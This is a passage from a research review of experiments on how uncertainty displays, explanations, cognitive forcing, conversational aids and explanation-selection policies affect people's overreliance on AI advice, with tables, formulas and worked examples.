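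The agreement and accuracy figures below come from the paper. Sensitivity (d′) and readiness to accept (c) follow from the agreement rates.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| One figure for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| A figure for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
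| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 1.02 | −0.70 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shaded words were meant as a warning, but they significantly raised agreement with the AI, by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they mainly made people more willing to accept its answers. One possible reason is that most words in an answer have little or no shading, which makes them look safe. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth. A model may split probability between two synonyms in a correct sentence and give a false number high probability. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

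The diagram of arguments instead led people to click links less often (0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 without uncertainty information) and search the web less (0.25 compared with 0.34). They were also less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check and skipped checking outside sources. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because outside checks had not helped much. Many people who checked still failed to find the errors, and one who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half the questions right.

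The experiment does not isolate the effect of how finely the uncertainty was marked, because the versions differed in other ways. The researchers asked the model to state its confidence in the whole answer and in each argument, but calculated the shading from word probabilities, and each version looked different on the screen. They left the figures uncorrected, as in current products, although models tend to be overconfident even when wrong. Corrected figures might have helped, as wording that matched the model's confidence did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

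Other tests of marked words are discouraging. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared uncertainty highlighting with a disclaimer and with help that withheld the direct answer. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the system. The disclaimer helped people choose when to rely on the model, but only on law-school admission questions. Withholding the answer made people better at relying on themselves, but they took significantly longer. In general, these measures reduced the use of good advice as well as bad.

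People may still like such displays. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that, compared with plain text, people preferred a version that coloured every phrase by a factuality score, trusted it more and rated its answers easier to check. These are only ratings, and higher trust is an improvement only if the answers deserve it. Highlighting seems more promising when it predicts what the reader will have to do. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a study in which programmers finished faster when a tool highlighted the code they would probably need to edit.

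Plain expressions of doubt have worked better. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a 2024 experiment with 404 people, a fictional search engine answered medical questions. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with them less and were more accurate. Impersonal wording, such as "there is uncertainty", was less effective.

All these displays treat the answer as either right or wrong. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have also assumed this in settings where it does not fit. One of their examples is *More is not better* (2026), in which Ojewale, Ryan and colleagues studied visual uncertainty cues for language models across personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions. Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under ambiguity, they do not know the probabilities but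 could in principle learn them. Under uncertainty in the strict sense, nobody can list the outcomes. A percentage beside an answer makes sense in the first two situations but has no clear meaning in the third, such as when someone is deciding whether to change careers.

### Does a useful explanation have to be checkable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a single principle to account for the mixed results on explanations. It argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's recommendation. For a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation reports the AI's real reasons. An invented justification that leads the reader to a decisive check is more useful than a true account of a thousand numerical weights.

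They compare the useful cases to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed colouring takes only one look at each connection. A route through a maze is also quick to check, as is a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Einstein's birthplace. The same kind of highlighting fails on a film review, because the review can contain all the enthusiastic phrases the AI picked out and still be negative overall.

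The principle also predicts that some explanations of the same kind will help more than others. If the question is which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route, drawing only the route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the reader would still have to find the other two routes. Drawing all three would help more. Nobody had tested this when Fok and Weld suggested it, but in a similar case, the study by Cohen and colleagues, students were helped by GPT-5's comments on every option of law-school questions.

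Checking has a limit of its own, which Fok and Weld illustrate with two people who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is. Each accepts the right answers and solves the rest alone:

Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

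Both judge the advice perfectly, but their final accuracy still depends mostly on their own skill.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it would have been true without the explanations. This perfect match is a reason for some suspicion, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they give no independent test of verifiability. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so one could always say that a failed explanation was not checkable enough.

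Later results only partly support the idea that content helps by making advice easier to check. The quotes in the Google DeepMind study made checking easier and improved accuracy, whereas unsorted search results left the reader too much work. But the words "I'm not sure" also improved people's accuracy, even though they gave people nothing to check. A warning with no information about the case can still help by stopping people from accepting an answer they had reason to doubt.

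Sources reduced overreliance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, although people opened one or more of them only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the names of reputable sources explain much of the effect. If so, people were judging credibility without verifying anything, which works only when the references are good. People also tend to trust answers with fabricated or irrelevant references until they check those references, according to research summarised in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025).

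The most serious problem with Fok and Weld's principle is that checkable content is not enough. The display with quotes, reasoning and verdicts contained everything needed for verification, yet when the AI was wrong, people using it did far worse than people with no help. Fok and Weld allow that motivation and presentation matter, but their principle concerns what a reader could check. Later evidence suggests that an aid must also leave the reader a reason to check. A weaker version of the principle does seem right: an explanation rarely helps people catch a specific error unless it makes that error easier to find.

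Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin from the value of information. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the facts of a case relate to the right answer. If R is the best average score that such a person can achieve with given information, then

R(facts, recommendation, explanation) = R(facts, recommendation)

The explanation adds no information, because a program calculated it from the facts and the recommendation. It can help people only because they don't get everything out of the facts themselves. In a chest X-ray example, Guo and colleagues estimated that ideal use of the patient's data would improve the score for biopsy decisions by about a quarter. LIME scores, SHAP scores and comparisons with similar patients each carried far less information than the data. Checking such an explanation therefore has limited value, even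 when it is easy to do.

The proof assumes that the reader already has the facts used to make the explanation. This is true of GPT-4's comments on income profiles, but not of a quote from a web page, which can add information that even an ideal decision-maker could use. This may be why quoted evidence did well in fact-checking. It also suggests that such evidence will be less useful for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. No document can settle that in advance, so evidence can at most correct the facts on which people base their estimate.

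## Does it help to let people ask questions or answer first?

A decision aid can give an explanation before or after a person has formed an opinion, either unasked or in reply to a question. When the aid shows its answer immediately, people can agree with it before they have thought about the case. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement to make people think at the moment they decide.

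### Answering first, waiting and asking for advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how well its flavour matched. The AI missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

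Some people saw the AI's suggestions and explanation immediately, and one version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the AI's output, or had to click a button to see it. These three forcing designs used the same explanation as the plain one.

| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
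|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance and recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they were shown wrong answers from the AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. For meals that the AI got right, the accuracy identity gives a rough estimate that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw its output immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people miss some good advice too. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from one another, so it is unclear whether answering first is any better than a plain delay.

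Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the more effective designs less, but the evidence is mixed. People rated the forcing designs as more complex. However, they did not find the task harder, and their wish to use the system often was not significantly lower (3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without). The conclusion rests mainly on a correlation between liking the system more and being less accurate when the AI was wrong. This correlation could arise even if people did not dislike forcing, because someone who likes an AI may follow it more readily in any design.

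Only people with a high need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, clearly disliked forcing. They were also the only group whose complete choices, ingredient and replacement together, became significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong. Forcing may therefore help most the people who already think hardest. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which requires some way to predict those cases.

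### Extra obstacles with language-model advice

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential procedure, in which people answer before they see the advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson point out in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that answering first is already a form of cognitive forcing. People who see an AI's answer straight away may therefore overrely on it more than these experiments suggest.

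Their own experiment therefore tested whether further obstacles help. The 400 participants answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After giving a first answer to each, they saw advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made the advice on the law-school questions right half the time.

One group saw plain advice with reasons. A second saw the same advice with a fixed sentence reminding them to verify it, and a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw text that argued for an answer without stating it or, for the jars, left out the final step of the calculation. The table covers the law-school questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. Sensitivity (d′) and readiness to accept (c) are calculated from the adoption rates.

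| Law-school questions | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting mostly made people less willing to change their answers, while the disclaimer seems to have made them better at telling right advice from wrong. Bo and colleagues measure this by the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted, which rose from 1.17 with plain advice to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). Neither of the other interventions raised the ratio significantly.

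The ratio is an imperfect measure because it also rises when people become stricter about accepting advice. For example, if someone with a d′ of 1 goes from accepting 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice to accepting 69% and 31%, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.2, even though their judgement is no better. The d′ values were higher with the disclaimer, but they come from only two questions, and the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons. The disclaimer was also identical on every answer, so it could not help people tell which answers were wrong. If it worked, it probably did so by making people read more carefully, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

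None of the measures raised the ratio significantly on the jars. When the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, leaving out the last step of the calculation reduced the use of harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but also that of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, people spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on plain advice.

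Later papers summarise this experiment in conflicting ways. Marusich and colleagues write that persistent disclaimers tend to improve appropriate reliance, but the original paper's abstract states that the interventions generally fail to improve it. The results support the abstract, with the possible exception that the disclaimer helped on one of the two tasks. No intervention significantly changed accuracy on either task.

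On the law-school questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to switch than after a right one (p = 0.02).

### Working through the AI's steps

A more demanding way to make people think is to have them do the AI's reasoning themselves. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in which 233 people judged whether ten claims were true. GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three smaller ones. For example, it split a claim about a trade agreement into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that it was created to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. Another language model had checked each smaller claim against passages from Wikipedia, and a program had combined the results into a verdict, which was right for seven of the ten claims.

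Everyone read the passages and gave a first answer before seeing the verdict. One group then saw only the verdict, and another also saw the AI's three steps and its answer to each. A third group judged the three parts themselves before seeing the verdict or the AI's steps and answers, and a fourth also rated how useful each passage was. The last two columns below are averages of the paper's results for individual claims.

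| | Accuracy | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| AI's steps shown | 67% | 86% | 24% |
| Person judges each step | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Person judges each step and rates passages | 62% | 74% | 32% |

The group that saw only the verdict was significantly more accurate than the others. He et al. argue that judging each step helps when the AI is misleading, but it helped only compared with seeing the AI's steps without working through them. People who judged the steps caught the same share of errors as those who saw only the verdict, and rejected more correct verdicts. The share of errors caught varied greatly between claims. Judging the steps raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on a false claim about a moth, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on a true claim about a hotel company.

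One likely reason is that people misjudged some of the smaller claims. They judged 73% of them correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all three right for a given claim only 39% of the time. Someone who got one wrong might then reject a correct verdict because it conflicted with that error. People who judged the smaller claims more accurately scored higher overall (70% against 58%), but they may have been better fact-checkers anyway, and they were still no more accurate than the AI alone.

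Villavicencio and colleagues summarise the study as showing a more critical mindset and more cognitive overload but no improvement in team performance. In fact, performance fell, and the increase in mental load was significant only for the group that also rated passages. He and colleagues inferred the critical mindset from lower agreement with the AI and a drop in confidence after people saw its advice. Neither shows better thinking if people also become warier of correct advice. Li and colleagues tested a milder version of the same idea, in which people had to open GPT-4's comments one at a time, and it did not improve accuracy either.

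### Asking the advisor questions

A conversation lets people ask for the reasons they want and skip the rest. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested conversational explanations with 306 people, who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Everyone answered alone first, then saw a prediction model's recommendation and could change their answer. The model was right on seven of the ten applicants.

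The explanations covered questions people might ask about a prediction. They included SHAP scores, the smallest change to the application that would reverse the result, and a tool for changing an entry and seeing the new prediction. One group explored these on a dashboard with tabs. Two groups used a scripted chat with buttons, and one of these chats steered people towards the features they had named as reasons for their first answer. Another group typed their own questions to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which ran the same tools and put the results into words. The final group saw the recommendation without any explanation.

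The shares of advice followed in this table are approximate, because they come from each group's average accuracy and agreement.

| | Minutes taken | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct first answers kept when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 76% | 70% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 85% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 52 | 90% | 87% | 23% | 67% |
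| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 45 | 85% | 85% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 87% | 93% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people much more willing to give up a correct answer, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. People who talked to GPT-4 took almost three times as long as those without explanations and gave up nearly all of their correct answers when the AI disagreed.

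GPT-4 users kept significantly fewer correct answers than dashboard users. The paper reports no significant difference between GPT-4 users and users of the scripted chats, so it does not establish that a language model is worse than a script. The GPT-4 group was also a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations.

He and colleagues attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do, but they did not measure this illusion. A direct test would compare how well people think they understand the advisor with how well they can predict what it will do, and check whether conversation widens the gap.

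Some of the data fit this idea. Participants named the three features they thought mattered most in each case. Among the groups that had explanations, the GPT-4 group was the worst at naming the features that most influenced the model's predictions, yet it rated the explanations about as clear and useful as the other groups did.

Other data suggest that false understanding is not the whole problem. People who felt they understood the important features tended to overrely more, but so did people whose choices actually matched the model's priorities. The two measures had almost equal correlations with keeping correct answers (−0.29 and −0.30). Real understanding may not have protected people because knowing what a model considers important is different from knowing when it is wrong.

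Simpler causes are possible. After an hour's work for a fixed payment and a few pence per correct answer, some people may have stopped resisting the advice. Some also asked the chatbot directly whether the applicant was creditworthy. If it repeated the model's prediction, they may have taken this for a second opinion. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

### Testing the person's own answer

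Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, criticises such designs for beginning with a recommendation and then defending it. He compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces a decision, even when unsure, and gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In Miller's view, cognitive forcing only delays Bluster's recommendation, because the explanation still covers only the machine's answer.

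He calls the alternative evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support. In his example, a doctor must choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. The aid highlights the three most likely without recommending one. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the aid lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetry, itching and recent change in colour as evidence against. The doctor can then examine another diagnosis in the same way.

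Miller bases this on research showing that experts often start with a hunch and then look for evidence that would support or refute it. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who reached an early conclusion and then tested it did best. A machine's recommendation interferes with this process by replacing the person's hunch and supplying mainly the evidence that favours the recommendation.

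The paper contains no experiment. Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster, but their preference shows little about which friend would improve their decisions. He also accepts that his approach is unlikely to reduce cognitive load, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

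*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) narrows the proposal to showing evidence for and against each option without a recommendation, an element that an experiment can isolate. This display cannot cause overreliance as defined here because there is no recommendation to follow, so a fair test has to compare the accuracy of the final decisions. The evidence can still mislead people. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), an aid of this type used weight of evidence, a score for how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis over its rivals. The aid reduced underreliance compared with showing only an explanation, and people drew more on the evidence than on their own background knowledge. That helps when the evidence is sound, but it could make people less able to notice when the evidence is flawed.

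Studies with language models have so far tested only parts of the proposal. The Delft chat that steered people towards their own reasons was based on Miller's idea. It brought no significant benefit over the ordinary scripted chat, but it used a script and still gave a recommendation. The two-sided text that Palod and colleagues tested also came with an answer. Jain and colleagues came closer by showing quotes without a verdict. The quotes improved accuracy on doubtful sentences, although the AI chose them without knowing what the reader thought.

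A language model could easily write evidence for and against whatever a person proposes, but options that nobody proposes are a harder problem. If a doctor never thinks of the correct diagnosis, evidence about the others can at best show that none of them fits. Miller's shortlist is meant to prevent such oversights, but it is also advice, and a doctor who trusts it may never consider the four diagnoses it leaves out.

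## How can a system choose which explanations to show?

A language model can write far more about a case than anyone will read. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, people did not make better decisions when they saw GPT-4's comments on every entry in a profile, or when they opened the comments one at a time in random order. For the second experiment, they built a selection policy, a rule that decides which comment to show next and when to stop. The policy needs a prediction of how each comment will change the reader's decision and a judgment about which decision the reader should make.

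### Predicting what the reader will decide

The prediction comes from a statistical model of the reader. Li and colleagues trained it on data from the people in the first experiment who had opened comments in random order, 45 of them on income and 40 on reoffending, with 15 cases each. The model represents what a person is thinking about the case at a given moment as a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Nobody observes these numbers or assigns them a meaning. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the highest possible probability to the decisions people actually made.

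The model has three parts:

Start: h₀ ~ P(h₀ | x, m)

Update: hₜ ~ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁, rₜ, aₜ)

Decision: y ~ P(y | hₙ)

Here x is the profile and m is the advisor's recommendation. In round t, rₜ is the comment shown, aₜ is the person's response to it (agree or disagree), and hₜ is the hidden state after that round. n is the number of comments read, and y is the final decision. The sign ~ means the quantity on the left follows the probability distribution on the right, and the vertical bar means "given".

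Someone who has just seen the profile and the recommendation is in state h₀. They read a comment on working hours, click "disagree" and move to h₁. After the last comment, the model turns the final state into a probability for each answer. Each state depends only on the previous state, the latest comment and the person's response to it, so it has to contain everything from earlier rounds that still matters.

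On cases held back from training, the model correctly predicted people's final decisions 74% of the time for income and 71% for reoffending. These figures are hard to judge on their own because people often follow an advisor, so a model that always predicted agreement would also be right much of the time.

Showing comments in random order produced good training data because any comment could appear in any position. But readers could stop after the required minimum, so the data from later rounds come mostly from people who wanted to continue. The model also describes an average reader. Li and colleagues found that the policy's benefits held across demographic groups and levels of knowledge about AI, but the policy doesn't adjust for a reader who knows the subject well.

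### Calculating a target decision

Nobody knows the right answer while an aid is in use, so the policy works towards a target decision that combines the advisor's recommendation with an estimate of what people would answer without help. To get that estimate, Li and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people judged profiles alone, then trained another model to predict their judgements. That model predicted the judgements correctly 81% of the time on income and 84% on reoffending.

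The method of combining the two comes from Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. A confusion matrix is a table of how often people give each answer when each answer is true. If a person answers i, the probability that the true answer is j is

P(j | i) = C(i, j) × p(j) / Σₖ [C(i, k) × p(k)]

C(i, j) is the share of cases with true answer j in which people answer i. p(j) is the model's probability for j, corrected for over- or underconfidence. The sum over every possible answer k makes the results add up to 1.

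In one example from Kerrigan and colleagues, a person mistook a blurred photograph of a bear for a dog. The image classifier gave "bear" a corrected probability of 0.78, and combining this with the person's answer still gave "bear" 0.74. Over a set of such distorted photographs, the person was wrong on 9.99% of images, the classifier on 11.1% and the combination on 6.62%. This improvement depends on having the classifier's probabilities. Kerrigan and colleagues note that if the person and the classifier each gave only a label, no weighting could beat the more accurate of the two, because a disagreement would not show which was right in that case.

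To apply the formula to a yes-or-no question, suppose that people answer "below $50,000" for 80% of those who earn less than that and for 30% of those who earn more. The advisor gives "above" a 65% probability, and the predicted human answer is "below". The products are 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 for "above" and 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28 for "below". "Below" therefore has 59% of the total and becomes the target. If the advisor had given "above" a probability of more than 73%, its own answer would have been the target. The rule is therefore close to the routing by confidence that Jain and colleagues tested, except that no person has looked at the case.

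That exception matters because Kerrigan and colleagues used answers from real people who had seen the image, and assumed that the person's mistakes and the classifier's are unrelated once the true answer is fixed. They found only weak dependence in their data. In the income task, however, the advisor's estimate and the predicted human judgement are both based on the same seven entries. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the formula can then count the same evidence twice. If 65% is the best estimate anyone could make from the profile, a human answer based on the same profile adds nothing. The chance of "above" is still 65%, but the formula lowers it to 41% and picks the wrong target.

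Nalisnick and colleagues also looked for the effect in data, and on the same kind of distorted photographs the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. With skin lesions and simulated people, better calibration did help when the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, which the classifier did not see. The target can still be useful, because a random forest makes errors in judging profiles and a prediction of human judgement may correct some of them. Li and colleagues report that the combination generally beat both the forest and unaided people in their tests. They advise running a pilot before adopting the method and, if combining the two brings no gain, aiming for the answer of whichever is more accurate.

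A simpler design differs mainly in its target. Shu and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Fukuchi and Yamada that chose explanations to bring the person's predicted decision as close as possible to the AI's output. Such a system can reduce underreliance, but whenever the AI is wrong, it steers the person towards the wrong answer.

### Scoring a comment and looking ahead

The policy scores a comment by how much it should raise the probability of the target decision:

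U(r, h) = log [P₁(r, h) / P₀(h)]

P₀(h) is the probability that a person in state h would make the target decision if they had to decide now. P₁(r, h) is the same probability after they read comment r. The score is positive if the comment makes the target decision more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

The system can't know in advance whether the reader will agree with the comment, so it treats both responses as equally likely:

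P₁(r, h) = ½ × P(target | h, r, agree) + ½ × P(target | h, r, disagree)

The assumption that a reader is equally likely to agree or disagree is convenient but probably wrong for many comments. Suppose that the probability of the target is 0.55 now, and would be 0.70 after a comment the reader agrees with and 0.30 after one they disagree with. The formula gives an average of 0.50, which is below 0.55, so the system rejects the comment. If four readers in five would agree, the true average is 0.62 and the comment would have helped. The assumption distorts only the planning, because the system uses the reader's real response once it has one. The training data contain people's responses, so the researchers could have estimated the chance of agreement for each comment.

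Since nobody can observe the hidden state either, the system keeps a probability distribution over the states the reader might be in. Call this belief B, and let ρ(B, r) be the average of U(r, h) over it. The value of all the comments still available is then

V(B, R) = max {0, max over r in R of [ρ(B, r) + V(B′, R without r)]}

R is the set of comments not yet shown, and B′ is the expected belief after the reader has seen r. For each comment r in R, the formula adds the immediate gain from showing it to the best total gain that could follow, then takes the largest sum. If no plan has a positive value, the system stops and the person decides. With seven comments, there are 13,700 possible sequences, including the one that shows nothing, and a computer can easily handle that many.

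The zero stands for stopping. Li and colleagues leave it out of the equation for V and give a separate rule, to stop when V is zero or less. I have included it in the equation because planning makes little sense without it. If every plan had to run through all the comments, they would all end in roughly the same place, and choosing between them would matter little.

### A worked example

Take an invented case with three comments, and assume for simplicity that the probabilities are known exactly.

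| Comments read | Probability of the target decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 |
| A, then B | 0.60 |
| B, then C | 0.70 |
| Any other two | Below 0.60 |
| All three | 0.65 |

Comment C does harm when it comes first but helps when it follows B. This might happen if B contains something the reader needs to understand C.

A policy that looks only one step ahead starts with A, because A gives a probability of 0.55, the highest any single comment can give. B is the better next choice and raises the probability to 0.60, and C then raises it to 0.65. A policy that looks further ahead starts with B, although A gives a higher probability at first, because B and C together give 0.70. Adding A would lower the probability to 0.65, so the policy stops after two comments.

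In natural logarithms, the gains of the one-step policy are

log(0.55/0.40) + log(0.60/0.55) + log(0.65/0.60) = 0.32 + 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.49

which equals log(0.65/0.40). For look-ahead they are

log(0.50/0.40) + log(0.70/0.50) = 0.22 + 0.34 = 0.56

which equals log(0.70/0.40). Every probability in the middle appears once above and once below the line and cancels out. The sum is always the log of the final probability over the initial one, so the plan with the largest total gain is also the plan that ends with the highest probability. In the real system this holds only approximately, because it averages over states it is unsure of.

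### Reading has no price

These formulas don't account for the effort of reading, so the policy would show a 40-word comment even if it raised the probability only from 0.700 to 0.701. It keeps the text short only when further comments would be useless or harmful.

A designer could subtract a fixed penalty k for each comment, so that a plan with n comments scores log(final/initial) − k × n. With a penalty of 0.10, B and C is still the best plan in the example, scoring 0.36 against 0.22 for A alone. If the penalty is between about 0.24 and 0.32, A alone is best, and above that the system should show nothing. The penalty also makes the one-step policy more short-sighted. At 0.10, it shows A and stops at 0.55, because adding B would gain only 0.09, which is less than the penalty.

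When each comment carries a penalty for the time it takes to read, scoring plans by the logarithm of the probability causes a problem. Doubling the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the score as much as doubling it from 0.40 to 0.80, so the policy would take up as much of a reader's time for a gain of 10 points as for one of 40. Without a penalty this is harmless, because only the ranking of plans matters and the logarithm doesn't change it. With a penalty, it would be more sensible to subtract it from the probability itself. A penalty of 0.02 would then mean that a comment has to bring at least two more readers in a hundred to the target. In the example, showing B and C remains the best plan up to a penalty of 0.15 per comment, and above that it is best to show nothing.

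Shu and colleagues penalized length when they trained a model to write hints for people trying to spot AI-written posts. They deducted 0.001 per token (a word or piece of a word) from a reward based on the log of the predicted chance that the reader answers correctly. A hundred extra tokens therefore had to raise a predicted chance of 0.60, for example, to about 0.66 to offset the penalty.

### The second experiment

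Li and colleagues tested the policy with 447 people who judged income and 397 who judged reoffending. Each person judged 15 cases that the researchers had not used to build any of the models. One group had no AI, and another saw only the recommendation. The other four groups saw the recommendation and comments, either all at once, one at a time in random order, one at a time in order of LIME's importance scores, or as the policy selected them.

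The table gives p-values for the comparisons in which the policy performed better. The analysis adjusted for people's backgrounds, their knowledge of AI and the accuracy of the recommendations they received.

| Policy compared with | Accuracy, income | Accuracy, reoffending | Overreliance, income | Overreliance, reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | <0.001 | Not reported as significant | 0.028 | 0.002 |
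| All comments at once | Not reported as significant | <0.001 | 0.014 | <0.001 |
| Random order | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| LIME order | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.034 | <0.001 |
| No AI | <0.001 | <0.001 | Not reported as significant | <0.001 |

On both tasks, overreliance was lower than with every other way of presenting the advice. On the reoffending task, people agreed with the forest's mistakes even less often than people who had not seen its advice. Underreliance did not differ significantly from that of any other group that received advice. People therefore accepted fewer wrong recommendations without clearly rejecting more right ones, which suggests that they distinguished between the two better rather than becoming more cautious in general. Some of this improvement comes from the target calculation, however, because the target determines which comments people see.

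On the income task, the paper reports no significant accuracy advantage for the policy over showing every comment. On the reoffending task, it reports none over showing no comments, which is the simplest alternative and arguably the most important comparison. So for reoffending, there is good evidence that the policy beats other ways of showing comments, but not that people decide more accurately with selected comments than with the recommendation alone.

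The accuracy identity may explain why overreliance fell clearly there while accuracy did not clearly rise. The forest was right on 62% of the reoffending cases and wrong on 38%, so a 10-point fall in overreliance adds only 3.8 points to accuracy, and a 6-point rise in underreliance would roughly cancel it. A change of that size could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

The advantage over LIME's order is small, but it appeared again on both tasks in a follow-up experiment with new participants, so I would not dismiss it. The first experiment alone is weak evidence. With five comparisons on each task, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.01, and the p-values were 0.041 and 0.047.

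### Fewer comments, or better ones?

People also read less with the policy:

| Average comments per case | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.88 | 4.71 |
| LIME order | 4.87 | 3.72 |
| Selected by the policy | 2.99 | 2.50 |

At about 40 words a comment, readers saw some 75 fewer words per income case under the policy than in random order. Li and colleagues conclude that the policy potentially lowered cognitive load, but their only evidence is the number of comments. The policy also decided when to stop, whereas readers of the random and LIME orders decided for themselves after the first few comments. A reader in the policy group who wanted a fourth comment might not have found the case any easier without it.

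People might have made better decisions simply because they had less to read. To test this, Li and colleagues ran the follow-up with about the same number of comments in every group, three per case on income and two or three on reoffending. They recruited 50 people for each of three groups on each task. People who saw the policy's comments were again more accurate than those who saw random comments (p = 0.044 on income and p < 0.001 on reoffending) and those who saw comments in LIME's order (p = 0.032 and p = 0.012). They also overrelied significantly less than people who saw random comments on both tasks, but the paper reports no such difference from LIME's order.

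Having fewer comments therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the choice of comments. This is plausible, but the follow-up matched only the average number of comments. The policy could still show one comment on an easy case and five on a hard one, while the other groups got two or three every time. Some of the gain may therefore come from adjusting the number of comments to the case. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees random comments, but exactly as many on each case as the policy would have shown. The follow-up also had no group that saw only the recommendation, so that comparison is still missing for reoffending.

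### Why importance to the advisor is a poor guide

A simple alternative is to comment on entries in LIME's order, which ranks them by their influence on the advisor and needs no data on human behaviour. But every reader may have already noticed the most influential entry, so a comment on it would change nothing. And when the advisor is wrong, its most influential entries are often the ones that caused the mistake.

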